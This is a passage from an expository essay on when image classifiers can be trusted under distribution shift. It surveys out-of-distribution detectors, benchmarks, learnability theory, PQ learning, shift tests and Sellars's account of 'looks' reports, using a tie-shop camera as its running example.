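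Wan and colleagues compared such methods by AUROC, here the probability that a score ranks a random familiar image above a random foreign one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of the softmax score against similar foreign images from 0.88 to 0.95. With 200 ImageNet classes, it raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 against similar images but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.88 against very different ones. They argue that a uniform target removes useful information, since a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. Replacing the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction raised the CIFAR-10 AUROC to 0.96.

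A detector fitted to sample outliers may learn to recognise those particular outliers. Lee and Kang fitted detectors to the features of finished networks, using several foreign collections. They tested each detector first on new images from a collection used to fit it, then on a collection that was not. For CIFAR-100, a linear detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 in the first test to 0.75 in the second, below the 0.81 of a score fitted to no foreign images. On ImageNet it fell from 0.99 to 0.92, still above the unfitted score's 0.89. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection did not harm performance in this way.

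Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on inputs that still belong to one of the classifier's known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift. In the shop, the classifier would detect scarves better but mislabel more items under the lamp.

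### Overconfidence far from the data

For confidence to indicate familiarity, it should fall as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in a very common kind of network it rises instead. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input.

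The proof multiplies almost any input x by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually stays in one region. From then on, each label's score is a straight line in α. Suppose "blue" has the score 3α + 1 and "green" has 2α + 4. At α = 5 the scores are 16 and 14, and the confidence in "blue" is 0.88. At α = 10 the scores are 31 and 24, and the confidence is 0.999. The gap keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two labels have identical slopes in that region, and identical slopes would be very unusual in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the gap by a constant, and the gap still grows without limit.

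Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then clipped the result back into the range of valid images. The network remained more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images. Its average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise.

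The theorem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, gives appropriately low confidence far from the data. Every term there is close to zero, so with two labels each gets a probability near 0.5.

One proposed method trains ReLU networks on noise images, and on the variation of each that produces the most confidence, while penalizing confident predictions on them. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence to 0.10 on noise, the minimum possible with ten labels, and to 0.26 on images of house numbers, without raising its test error. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, average confidence was 0.76 before and after. Training on noise evidently does little to reduce confidence on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar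 objects. Multiplying an input by a large enough factor could also still produce extreme confidence, although the factor typically needed rose from 8 to 45.

Another response is to use a Bayesian method, which averages the predictions from a range of plausible parameters instead of relying on a single set, in the hope that those predictions will differ far from the training data. Li and colleagues applied a version of this to the last layer of a network that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples of these classes, the range of plausible parameters narrowed, but images from other classes remained just as common. The network became worse at detecting those images, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

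### The likelihood paradox

Bishop's proposal uses a generative model rather than the classifier's confidence. The model is trained on the inputs without their labels and estimates a probability density p(x) for any image. A natural score is S(x) = log p(x).

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with Glow, a model that reversibly converts an image into a list of numbers, z, that should follow a bell curve. The log-likelihood of the image is the log-density of z plus a term for how much the transformation stretches space around the image. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

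A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle images, assigned higher likelihood to house numbers from SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per value and the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

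The stretching term looked like the cause at first, but the paradox persisted in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the variance of the data. A one-dimensional case shows how this works. If a model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², and new data have mean 0 and variance v, the average log-likelihood of the new data is

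−½ log(2πσ²) − v/(2σ²)

This rises as v falls, so data that cluster more tightly around the mean than the training data get a higher likelihood. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood further. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

A high density therefore doesn't make an input typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. But the tosses will almost certainly produce about 600 heads, because sequences with about that many are vastly more numerous, though individually less probable. Similarly, a plain grey image may have a higher density than any photograph of a dog, even though nearly all the probability belongs to images that look nothing like it.

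The explanation suggests a different test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This test would flag house numbers because 2.39 bits is too low for a CIFAR-10 image. But contrast alone changes the likelihood, so the test may miss an image from outside the training distribution if it has the right contrast. Li and colleagues note that different definitions of typicality can flag very different inputs, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

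Li and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain the difficulty. The odds that an image is foreign depend on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x | familiar), and a generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. To get the numerator, someone has to specify what foreign images are like, and a better model of the training data doesn't remove that need. When Li and colleagues made a simple model of ImageNet features fit the training data progressively worse, it got steadily better at detecting foreign images. The training loss of a modern diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also failed to detect foreign images.

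### Current benchmarks

Most recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a benchmark that specifies the familiar data and the foreign test collections. It separates near-OOD collections, which resemble the familiar classes in content or appearance, from far-OOD ones, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). The boundary between near and far is partly a convention. OpenOOD counts iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far from ImageNet, while the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists it as near.

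Researchers report a detector's AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They also report the share of inputs from outside the training distribution that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inputs from inside it.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tests 18 detectors on networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors on an older network, ResNet-50, and a newer one, ViT-B/16.

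| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Every detector here did better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones, and their ranking depended on the network. The plain Mahalanobis score was close to chance on near-OOD images with ResNet-50, but it was among the best with ViT-B/16. Energy did better than the softmax on far-OOD images with one network and worse with the other, as one might expect if training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

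Shin and Kim attribute the weakness on near-OOD images to the features. An image of a similar object from outside the training classes activates the characteristic features of its predicted class much as a real member would. For each class, they picked the 16 most characteristic directions in feature space and measured how unusual an image was along those directions alone. Adding this measure to the scores of 18 existing detectors improved near-OOD detection for every detector on all seven networks they tried. On the three standard benchmark networks, though, no combination reached 0.82.

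Stronger networks do better. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large network that labels 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and reported the best detector for each collection. On NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD collections, the best AUROC was 0.97, and the detector with the lowest error accepted 17% of the foreign images. These results are optimistic because the best detector was picked after the test, whereas an engineer has to choose one beforehand.

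Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from 655 mislabelled pictures in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Because these pictures were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, a detector can't reject them by recognising a different source. The best detector on EVA02-L accepted 65% of them as familiar.

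Networks that match images with text can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flag it if the other names fit better. In a further experiment, a language model supplied lists of similar things outside the 1,000 classes, and the best system still accepted 51% of the foreign pictures. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the foreign objects, it accepted 6%. The features therefore contained enough information to separate most of these pictures, but the system lacked a specification of the alternatives, which the ratio in Bayes' theorem also requires.

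Results on photographs may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no labelled failures had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

### What membership can establish

Even a perfect detector of this kind would represent only whether an input belongs to the training distribution, which is just one of the conditions that affect reliability. The teal tie's label is doubtful although the tie belongs to the distribution, and the paisley tie may well be labeled correctly although it falls outside. Li and colleagues argue from such mismatches that the whole family of methods tests for the wrong thing.

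A single image can also belong to more than one distribution. The image in case (c) also occurs in daylight, so even exact knowledge of p(x) would give no reason to flag it. A detector could compare whole batches and find that ties that look green have become twice as common since six o'clock, but the same change would occur if the shop had put its green ties on sale.

In case (b) the image does contain evidence of the lamp, but the features may not preserve it. If the network has learned to ignore the colour of the light, the tie's features stay near the blue mean, the label stays right and a Mahalanobis detector correctly raises no alarm. If the lamp instead moves the features from the blue mean at (4, 1) to the green mean at (−4, 1), the label is wrong, but the distance to the nearest class mean is zero, so the detector again raises no alarm. An energy or softmax score could fail in the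 same way because it also depends on these features.

The training distribution can also include conditions in which the classifier is unreliable. If one in ten training photographs were taken under the lamp and the network never learned to label them correctly, it would mislabel a tie photographed under the lamp, even though such photographs are within the distribution.

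## The view that reliability can be certified under stated assumptions

Confidence scores and detectors both miss case (c), and so must any other method that uses only the images. Suppose the camera takes exactly the same photographs one evening in two possible worlds, but every tie that is blue in one world is green in the other. The camera gives the same labels in both, so if it is wrong about 5% of the ties in one world, it is wrong about 95% in the other. An estimate of its error rate that uses only the photographs must be the same in both worlds. Since the true rates are 90 percentage points apart, the estimate is off by at least 45 points in one of them.

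Case (c) applies this argument to a single photograph that could show either a green tie in daylight or a blue one under the lamp. The argument also covers covariate shift, where the correct label for each image never changes. If none of the evening's images occurred in training, the correct labels in the two worlds can be the same for every training image but differ for every image that evening. Each world then has its own fixed rule connecting images to labels, and the training data fit both rules equally well.

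People who hold the third view accept this limit. They state an assumption that excludes one of the worlds, then prove a bound on the classifier's errors that holds if the assumption is true.

### When detection is impossible

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a detector can be learned with a guarantee. In their setting, an algorithm trains only on labelled examples of the familiar classes. Later, an unknown share of its inputs comes from outside those classes, and it must flag these and label the rest. They call detection learnable over a collection of possible situations if a single algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest error its available rules permit, using a number of examples that suffices for every situation in the collection.

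They proved that detection is not learnable over all possible situations unless the available rules all divide familiar from foreign inputs in the same way. The difficulty arises when the same input can be either familiar or foreign. Suppose one image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 30% of foreign ones. If a tenth of all inputs are foreign, accepting the image adds 3 points to the error rate and rejecting it adds 9. If half are foreign, accepting it adds 15 points and rejecting it adds 5. The training examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't determine which choice is better.

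Fang and colleagues proved that assuming familiar and foreign inputs never coincide still doesn't make detection learnable for many sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. (Rules that compare one number with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single input either label but can't label the lower of two inputs "high" and the higher one "low".) When there is no shift, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning works. For fully connected neural networks, detection under the assumption of no overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs form a finite set, but even for the tiny images in CIFAR-10, the number of possibilities has more than 7,000 digits.

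In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied several assumptions about the distributions and found more encouraging results under a weaker definition of success. *Uniform* learnability requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every distribution the assumption allows. The weaker definition, *non-uniform* learnability, lets the number of examples depend on the distribution, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector.

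| Assumption about familiar and foreign inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
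| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a bounded size |

Their basic algorithm lists every situation that could have produced the training examples and accepts an input only if it is familiar in all of them. Suppose, for example, that each input is a number between 0 and 1, and foreign inputs are always more than 0.1 from familiar ones. Any input within 0.1 of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector can safely accept it. If the range is divided into ten cells of width 0.1, one training example in a cell is enough to accept the whole cell. With 2,000 examples, the chance that any cell holding at least 0.5% of the familiar inputs contains no example is below 0.001, and the remaining cells together hold less than 5% of those inputs. The detector therefore almost certainly rejects fewer than 5% of familiar inputs,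 and it accepts no foreign ones. If familiar inputs could lie anywhere on an endless line, the number of cells would be unlimited, and no number of examples fixed in advance would be enough.

The distance of 0.1 does all the work here, and the training data can't confirm it, because they contain no foreign inputs.

### Abstaining where the consistent rules disagree

Another kind of assumption concerns the rule that connects inputs to labels. Suppose the camera reduces each tie to one number, its blueness, and the shop owner assumes that some fixed threshold separates green ties from blue ones. In the training set, the highest tie labelled green is at 0.3 and the lowest labelled blue is at 0.6, so the true threshold must lie between these two values. Every threshold in that range labels a tie at 0.2 green and a tie at 0.7 blue. The label depends on the choice of threshold only for ties between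 0.3 and 0.6. A learner that abstains on those ties and labels all others makes no mistakes, whichever ties appear in the evening.

The drawback is reduced coverage. If every evening tie has a blueness of 0.45, the learner abstains on all of them. But it seldom abstains on ties like those in training. A new tie falls in the gap only if, once added to the training ties, it is the highest green tie or the lowest blue one. With 99 training ties and one new tie from the same source, the chance of this is at most 2 in 100.

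"Knows what it knows" learning applies the same idea to inputs that arrive one at a time in any order. The learner answers when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it abstains and is told the correct label. With 50 candidate rules, one of them correct, it can abstain at most 49 times, because each label eliminates at least one rule. With a continuous range of thresholds there is no such limit, because each label only narrows the gap and an adversary can always choose another tie inside it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) notes that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn under such harsh conditions.

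### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the learner all the test inputs at once, without labels. In their model, *PQ learning*, the labelled training examples come from a distribution P and the test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner outputs a classifier and a set S of inputs it will classify. It succeeds if the share of P it rejects, plus the share of Q it both accepts and mislabels, is at most a small number ε. It must do this with high probability for every pair of distributions.

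The definition limits rejections only on P because Q could consist entirely of ties in the gap, in which case the learner should reject them all. The share of Q that the learner rejects is still at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of inputs.

The definition also counts errors as a share of all test inputs, not just the answered ones. A classifier that answers 4% of the evening's ties and mislabels half of those has a PQ error of 2% but a selective risk of 50%.

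Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs a known class of rules that contains the true one. It works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h by choosing the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the training examples. Begin by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
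3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ and return to step 2.
4. If it doesn't, stop. Use h on the inputs that are still accepted and abstain on the rest.

The program can find the rival by ordinary training on an artificial data set. This set contains n + 1 copies of each of the n training examples, with h's labels, and one copy of each accepted test input, with the opposite of h's label. Contradicting h on a single training example therefore adds more errors than contradicting h on every accepted test input could remove. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

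Suppose h puts the threshold at 0.45 and ε is 0.05. Of 100 evening ties, 30 lie between 0.3 and 0.45 and 20 between 0.45 and 0.6. A rival classifier with its threshold just above 0.3 labels the 30 ties blue, so Rejectron rejects that range. Another with its threshold just below 0.6 labels the 20 ties green, so Rejectron rejects that range too. No other rival remains, and the camera classifies the other 50 ties. If only three ties had fallen between 0.3 and 0.6, no rival could have disagreed with h on more than 5% of the ties, so Rejectron would have accepted all 100, with at most three errors.

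Errors are rare because the true rule is itself a possible rival, since it belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h mislabelled more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on every mislabelled input, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejections on P are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training example. When the class is simple enough, a region that contains none of n training examples is likely to have low probability under P.

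With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε\* and the error on Q at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Thresholds have a VC dimension d of 1. With a million training ties, a million test ties and δ = 0.01, the owner gets at most 1.1% rejections and 2.2% errors. A class with a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a modern neural network, would need about 20 billion training examples and as many test examples to bring ε\* down to 10%. Much of this data requirement is unavoidable. Without shift, the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under shift no algorithm can do better than the order of √(d/n) for some classes. Under shift, a hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the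 bound only about tenfold.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if the class only nearly contains the true rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. Ignoring constants, when η is 1%, the best possible guarantee is a combined rate of 10%.

A version of the guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows h picks the test inputs. An ordinary selective classifier has no defence against an adversary who finds one input it misclassifies and submits that input a thousand times. Rejectron can detect the repetition, because a rival classifier that disagrees with h on that input disagrees with it on a thousand test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simplified relative of the algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower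 and upper case. Most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

However, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Anyone with a detector that reliably caught such attacks could in principle turn it into a classifier that withstood somewhat smaller ones, though the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. This result applies to a detector fixed before the attack, whereas Rejectron decides what to reject after seeing the whole batch.

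### Rejecting a whole batch

Rejectron relies on a program that can find the rule in a class with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. Theorists looking for faster algorithms tried a coarser task, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), in which the learner doesn't have to decide which individual examples are the problem. A TDS learner examines the unlabelled test set and either rejects all of it or accepts it and outputs a classifier with an error of at most ε on that set. It must accept, with high probability, when the test distribution is the same as the training distribution.

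Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner if the algorithms have to work for every training distribution. TDS learning is therefore no easier than PQ learning in that setting, even though it sounds easier.

If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier can answer every input. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the two distributions, and the construction turns this test on batches into a test on single inputs. Suppose the learner's probability of accepting is 0.3 higher for a batch of 100 daylight ties than for a batch of 100 evening ties. Replacing the daylight ties with evening ones, one at a time, lowers this probability by 0.3 in total, so at least one of the 100 replacements lowers it by 0.003 or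 more. With the other 99 ties fixed as they were at that step, the learner can very weakly distinguish a daylight tie from an evening tie in the remaining place.

The algorithm combines many such weak detectors to divide the input space into regions. In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses the classifier that the learner outputs. It abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs. In the remaining regions, which contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer because few test inputs will fall there.

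Earlier work had shown that PQ learning is hard for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of the input's features with a threshold. Because of the equivalence, TDS learning of halfspaces must be equally hard. An efficient algorithm for either would also efficiently learn DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions joined by "or", and theorists have been trying to do that for decades. The difficulty remains even if a clear margin separates the two classes.

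There are two known ways round it for halfspaces. One is to assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, for which efficient TDS algorithms exist. The other, which Klivans and colleagues introduce, is to let the learner, before it sees the test set, request labels for inputs it chooses. It can then locate the boundary precisely, classify inputs well away from it and abstain on those nearby. For the shop, this would mean having cloth dyed in particular shades and asking someone to name the colours.

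### One tie at a time

In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) studies a learner that must label each of T inputs, or abstain, before seeing the next. Some inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution and an adversary inserts the others, but the learner isn't told which are which. Abstaining counts as a fault on an input from the distribution but not on an inserted one. After each decision, the learner sees the correct label.

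Montasser's algorithm uses *brackets*, pairs of rules that enclose other rules. For example, the thresholds 0.40 and 0.45 form a bracket around every threshold in that range. The bracket answers "green" below 0.40 and "blue" above 0.45, and it abstains in between, where its two rules differ. It therefore never makes a mistake that a threshold of 0.42 would have avoided. The algorithm abstains at first, then builds a collection of brackets from the inputs it has seen. For each new input, it picks a bracket at random and follows it. Brackets that have given wrong answers become less likely to be picked. From time to time, the algorithm builds a new collection from the longer history.

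If some rule in the class gets every label right, errors and wrongful abstentions can each be kept to about √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That would be about 1,000 of each in a million ties. Earlier work proved that for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, any algorithm that doesn't know the distribution must make on the order of √T errors or √T wrongful abstentions. Reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, and Montasser's algorithm has a setting that controls the balance.

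When no rule fits all the labels, the guaranteed bound rises to about T^(2/3), or 10,000 when T is a million, and it now limits only how many more errors the learner makes than the best rule in the class. If lamplight makes every threshold misclassify about a third of the ties, the learner may misclassify about a third too.

### Tests for harmful shift without labels

Neural networks are too complex for most of these bounds, but searching for rival classifiers also works as a practical test. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses this search in a method called Detectron. Detectron trains new networks to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. It then does the same with batches of held-out inputs from the training distribution. If disagreement is much easier to produce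 on the new batch, the training data probably don't determine the labels there, and the test raises an alarm.

With the false-alarm rate set to 5% and only ten tissue slides, Detectron detected that the slides came from a different hospital in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10.1, a second collection of photographs in the CIFAR-10 categories, its advantage was small with ten images (37% against 33%) but larger with 50 (92% against 74%). The inputs on which the networks disagreed first also tended to be the ones that the deployed network had mislabelled.

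An alarm still doesn't prove that the deployed network is wrong. In cases (a) and (b), networks trained only on daylight images may be able to label yellowish images differently from one another, and the test may raise the same alarm in both cases, although the labels are right in case (a). In case (c) the test raises no alarm, because a rival network can't give the image a new label without contradicting the training data.

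*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It computes twelve signals from the classifier's outputs, including the largest softmax probability and the energy score. A simple model, fitted to labelled examples from the original source, converts these signals into a probability that each answer is right. The filter averages these probabilities separately over the original test set and the user's unlabelled data. It labels the classifier suitable only if a statistical test rules out a drop larger than the margin, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

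The filter was tested in nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images from different years and regions. Accuracy had fallen by more than three points in about 8,400 of them, and the filter didn't declare the classifier suitable in any of those. But the guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the user's data, or if their calibration error is known and the filter can correct for it. Suppose the probabilities put the camera's accuracy under the lamp at 90% when it is really 60%. The owner could allow for the 30-point error by requiring a much higher estimate, but would need labelled evening ties to discover the error. Pouget and colleagues state that without such calibration they can guarantee nothing about false approvals, and that achieving it is impossible without assumptions about how the two sources differ. The two worlds at the start of this section show why,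 since the same probabilities can't be right in both.

### Buying a few labels

Labels from the new setting quickly remove the difficulty. If the camera's error rate is either 5% or 95%, checking three randomly chosen ties and going with the majority identifies the correct rate more than 99% of the time. Finer distinctions take more labels, but fewer than 400 are enough to estimate any error rate to within about five percentage points with 95% confidence.

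Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use a small labelled sample to find out where and how often an old classifier fails. On one half of the sample, they record whether the old classifier was right about each input and train a second model, the audit model, to predict this. When there are only two labels, the audit model's probability replaces the old confidence. If the camera labels an input "green" with 0.95 confidence but the audit model gives that label a 0.10 chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.10 for green and 0.90 for blue. They use the other half to calibrate prediction sets in the usual conformal way.

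The usual average guarantee, here 90%, then holds for inputs from the new source, however poor the audit model is. A second version of the method aims for 90% separately among inputs where the old classifier is reliable and inputs where it isn't. That guarantee weakens if the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group. If the unreliable group makes up 20% of inputs and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guarantee for that group falls from 90% to 79%.

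Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides, 90% of them from the original hospital and 10% from another, with between 200 and 2,000 new labels. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on slides where the old classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave needlessly large prediction sets. The audit model improved coverage on the difficult slides while keeping the sets small. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the quality of the audit model, because a very small sample may not be enough to train it.

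In case (c), the audit model, like any other score, can learn only an average for the two ties. If that average is near one half, the prediction set will contain both colours.

### Where the assumption comes from

All these certificates depend on assumptions that the unlabelled inputs can't establish. In *Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions*, Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues start from the premise that confidence in any prediction of unknown information relies on prior knowledge of the domain. One of their examples assumes a known limit on how fast the probability of a label changes as the input changes. Suppose the probability that a tie is blue can change by at most 2 for each unit of measured blueness. If 95% of ties within 0.05 of a certain reading are blue, then, apart from sampling error, a tie at exactly that reading has at least an 85% chance of being blue. Conformal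 prediction can't give this kind of guarantee about an individual input without such assumptions, but the guarantee fails if the true limit is 20 instead of 2.

Labelled data can refute an assumption of this kind. A green tie at 0.7 and a blue one at 0.6 would show that no single threshold is right. But data that fit the assumption don't confirm it for new kinds of input. Suppose very dark green ties also have a blueness above 0.9, and the training set contains nothing above 0.8. Every threshold that fits the data labels such a tie blue, so a learner that assumes a threshold wrongly labels it blue instead of abstaining. If the owner had assumed only that blue ties occupy some interval, the learner would have abstained above 0.8, because the interval might end anywhere above that. With no assumption, any labelling of the unseen ties is possible, so the learner has to abstain on all of them.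 The owner therefore determines how readily the learner abstains by choosing a class before the learner receives any data.

The assumption that correct labels stay fixed is sometimes justified. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that detects illegal images. US law defines such images by their content alone, so an image's correct label stays the same until the law changes, even if people find new ways to evade the software. They also warn against using PQ learning where abstention does harm. A face classifier trained mainly on images of light-skinned people may abstain far more often on images of dark-skinned people, and the proper remedy is to collect better data.

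In the shop, the assumption that each image has one correct label fails. Adding a light meter's reading to the input would fix this, because the blue tie under the lamp and the green tie in daylight would become different inputs, and a single fixed rule could label both correctly. Case (c) would then change from concept shift to covariate shift, which PQ learning can handle. All the training ties have daylight readings, so a rival rule can reverse every label under the lamp and still fit the training data. If enough of the test ties are lamp-lit, Rejectron therefore abstains on them. This works only if the owner thinks to add the meter and chooses a class containing rules that use its reading.

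## The view that a reporter must know its standard conditions

The light meter would help only because the shop owner knows that lighting changes how colours look. In the methods described so far, people have this kind of knowledge and use it to choose the calibration data, the assumptions or the sensors. On the fourth view, a system whose reports express knowledge must have this kind of knowledge itself. Sellars argued for this in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which is about human observers. Other philosophers have since applied his argument to machines.

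### John in the tie shop

John sells neckties. He learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. Every evening he names the colours of his stock, and anyone present nods. Then he installs electric light. His neighbour Jim comes in for a tie, and John offers him a green one. Jim takes him outside, where the tie is blue. John wonders whether electric light changes the colour of ties and daylight changes it back. Jim replies that this would be a strange kind of change, and that John can't have seen that the tie was green, because it wasn't.

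The next time somebody asks about the tie, John suppresses his first impulse to call it green and says that it is blue. He infers this from what happened with Jim rather than seeing it, and he knows no other way to report what he sees. Later he learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, points out that John needs some way of establishing a tie's colour other than his first response to it. He has several, including his response to the same tie outdoors, other people's judgments and his belief that carrying a tie through a door doesn't change its colour. John can therefore deal with case (c), where a blue tie under the lamp looks exactly like a green one in daylight, but the camera over the counter can't, because it has only the image.

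### "Looks" as withheld endorsement

On Sellars's account, seeing that a tie is green and having it look green may be exactly alike as experiences, and both involve the claim that the tie is green. The reports differ in how the speaker treats that claim. A speaker endorses it by saying "John sees that the tie is green", attributes it to John's experience without endorsing it by saying "The tie looks green to John", and rejects it by saying "It merely looks green". Sellars therefore denies that "It looks green" reports a second and safer fact, which holds whatever colour the tie really is.

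A speaker can endorse only part of what an experience claims. Someone who says "The tree looks bent" endorses the claim that there is a tree but not that it is bent. Sellars adds that a speaker can endorse a claim later, when the reason for doubt has gone. After checking a green tie outside, John might say that he had seen its colour correctly in the shop, although at the time he was certain only of how it looked. The account also explains how a tie can look red without looking scarlet, crimson or any other shade, since the claim in the experience may simply be that the tie is red.

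Brandom uses the same idea to explain why people seem unable to be wrong about how things look to them. When they say how things look, they make no commitment that could turn out false. Brandom concludes that such statements aren't reports, although Sellars says "X looks green to me now" does report something about the speaker's experience. deVries and Coates object that Brandom misreads Sellars's analysis and neglects the sensory side of experience, which Sellars thought was there in addition to any claim. The argument about standard conditions, however, depends on endorsement, not on what sensations are.

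A person needs the concept of being green to withhold the claim that a tie is green. According to Sellars, this concept involves the ability to tell colours by looking, which in turn involves knowing where to put a thing to see its colour. If a customer asks why a tie looks green, John can explain that a blue tie looks green because blue things look green in this kind of light, or that a green tie in daylight looks green because it is green.

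It is a necessary truth that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions. Sellars denies that this defines "red", because "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look as they are. People ordinarily specify those conditions with a vague, open-ended list, so an owner who tried to fit the camera with a sensor for every item would never know that the list was complete.

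Sellars then considers whether someone could have the concept of green merely by responding to green things with "This is green" whenever the conditions happen to be standard. A camera trained and used only in daylight would fit this description. He answers that the conditions must be right for judging colour, and that the subject must also know they are right.

### Two requirements for knowledge

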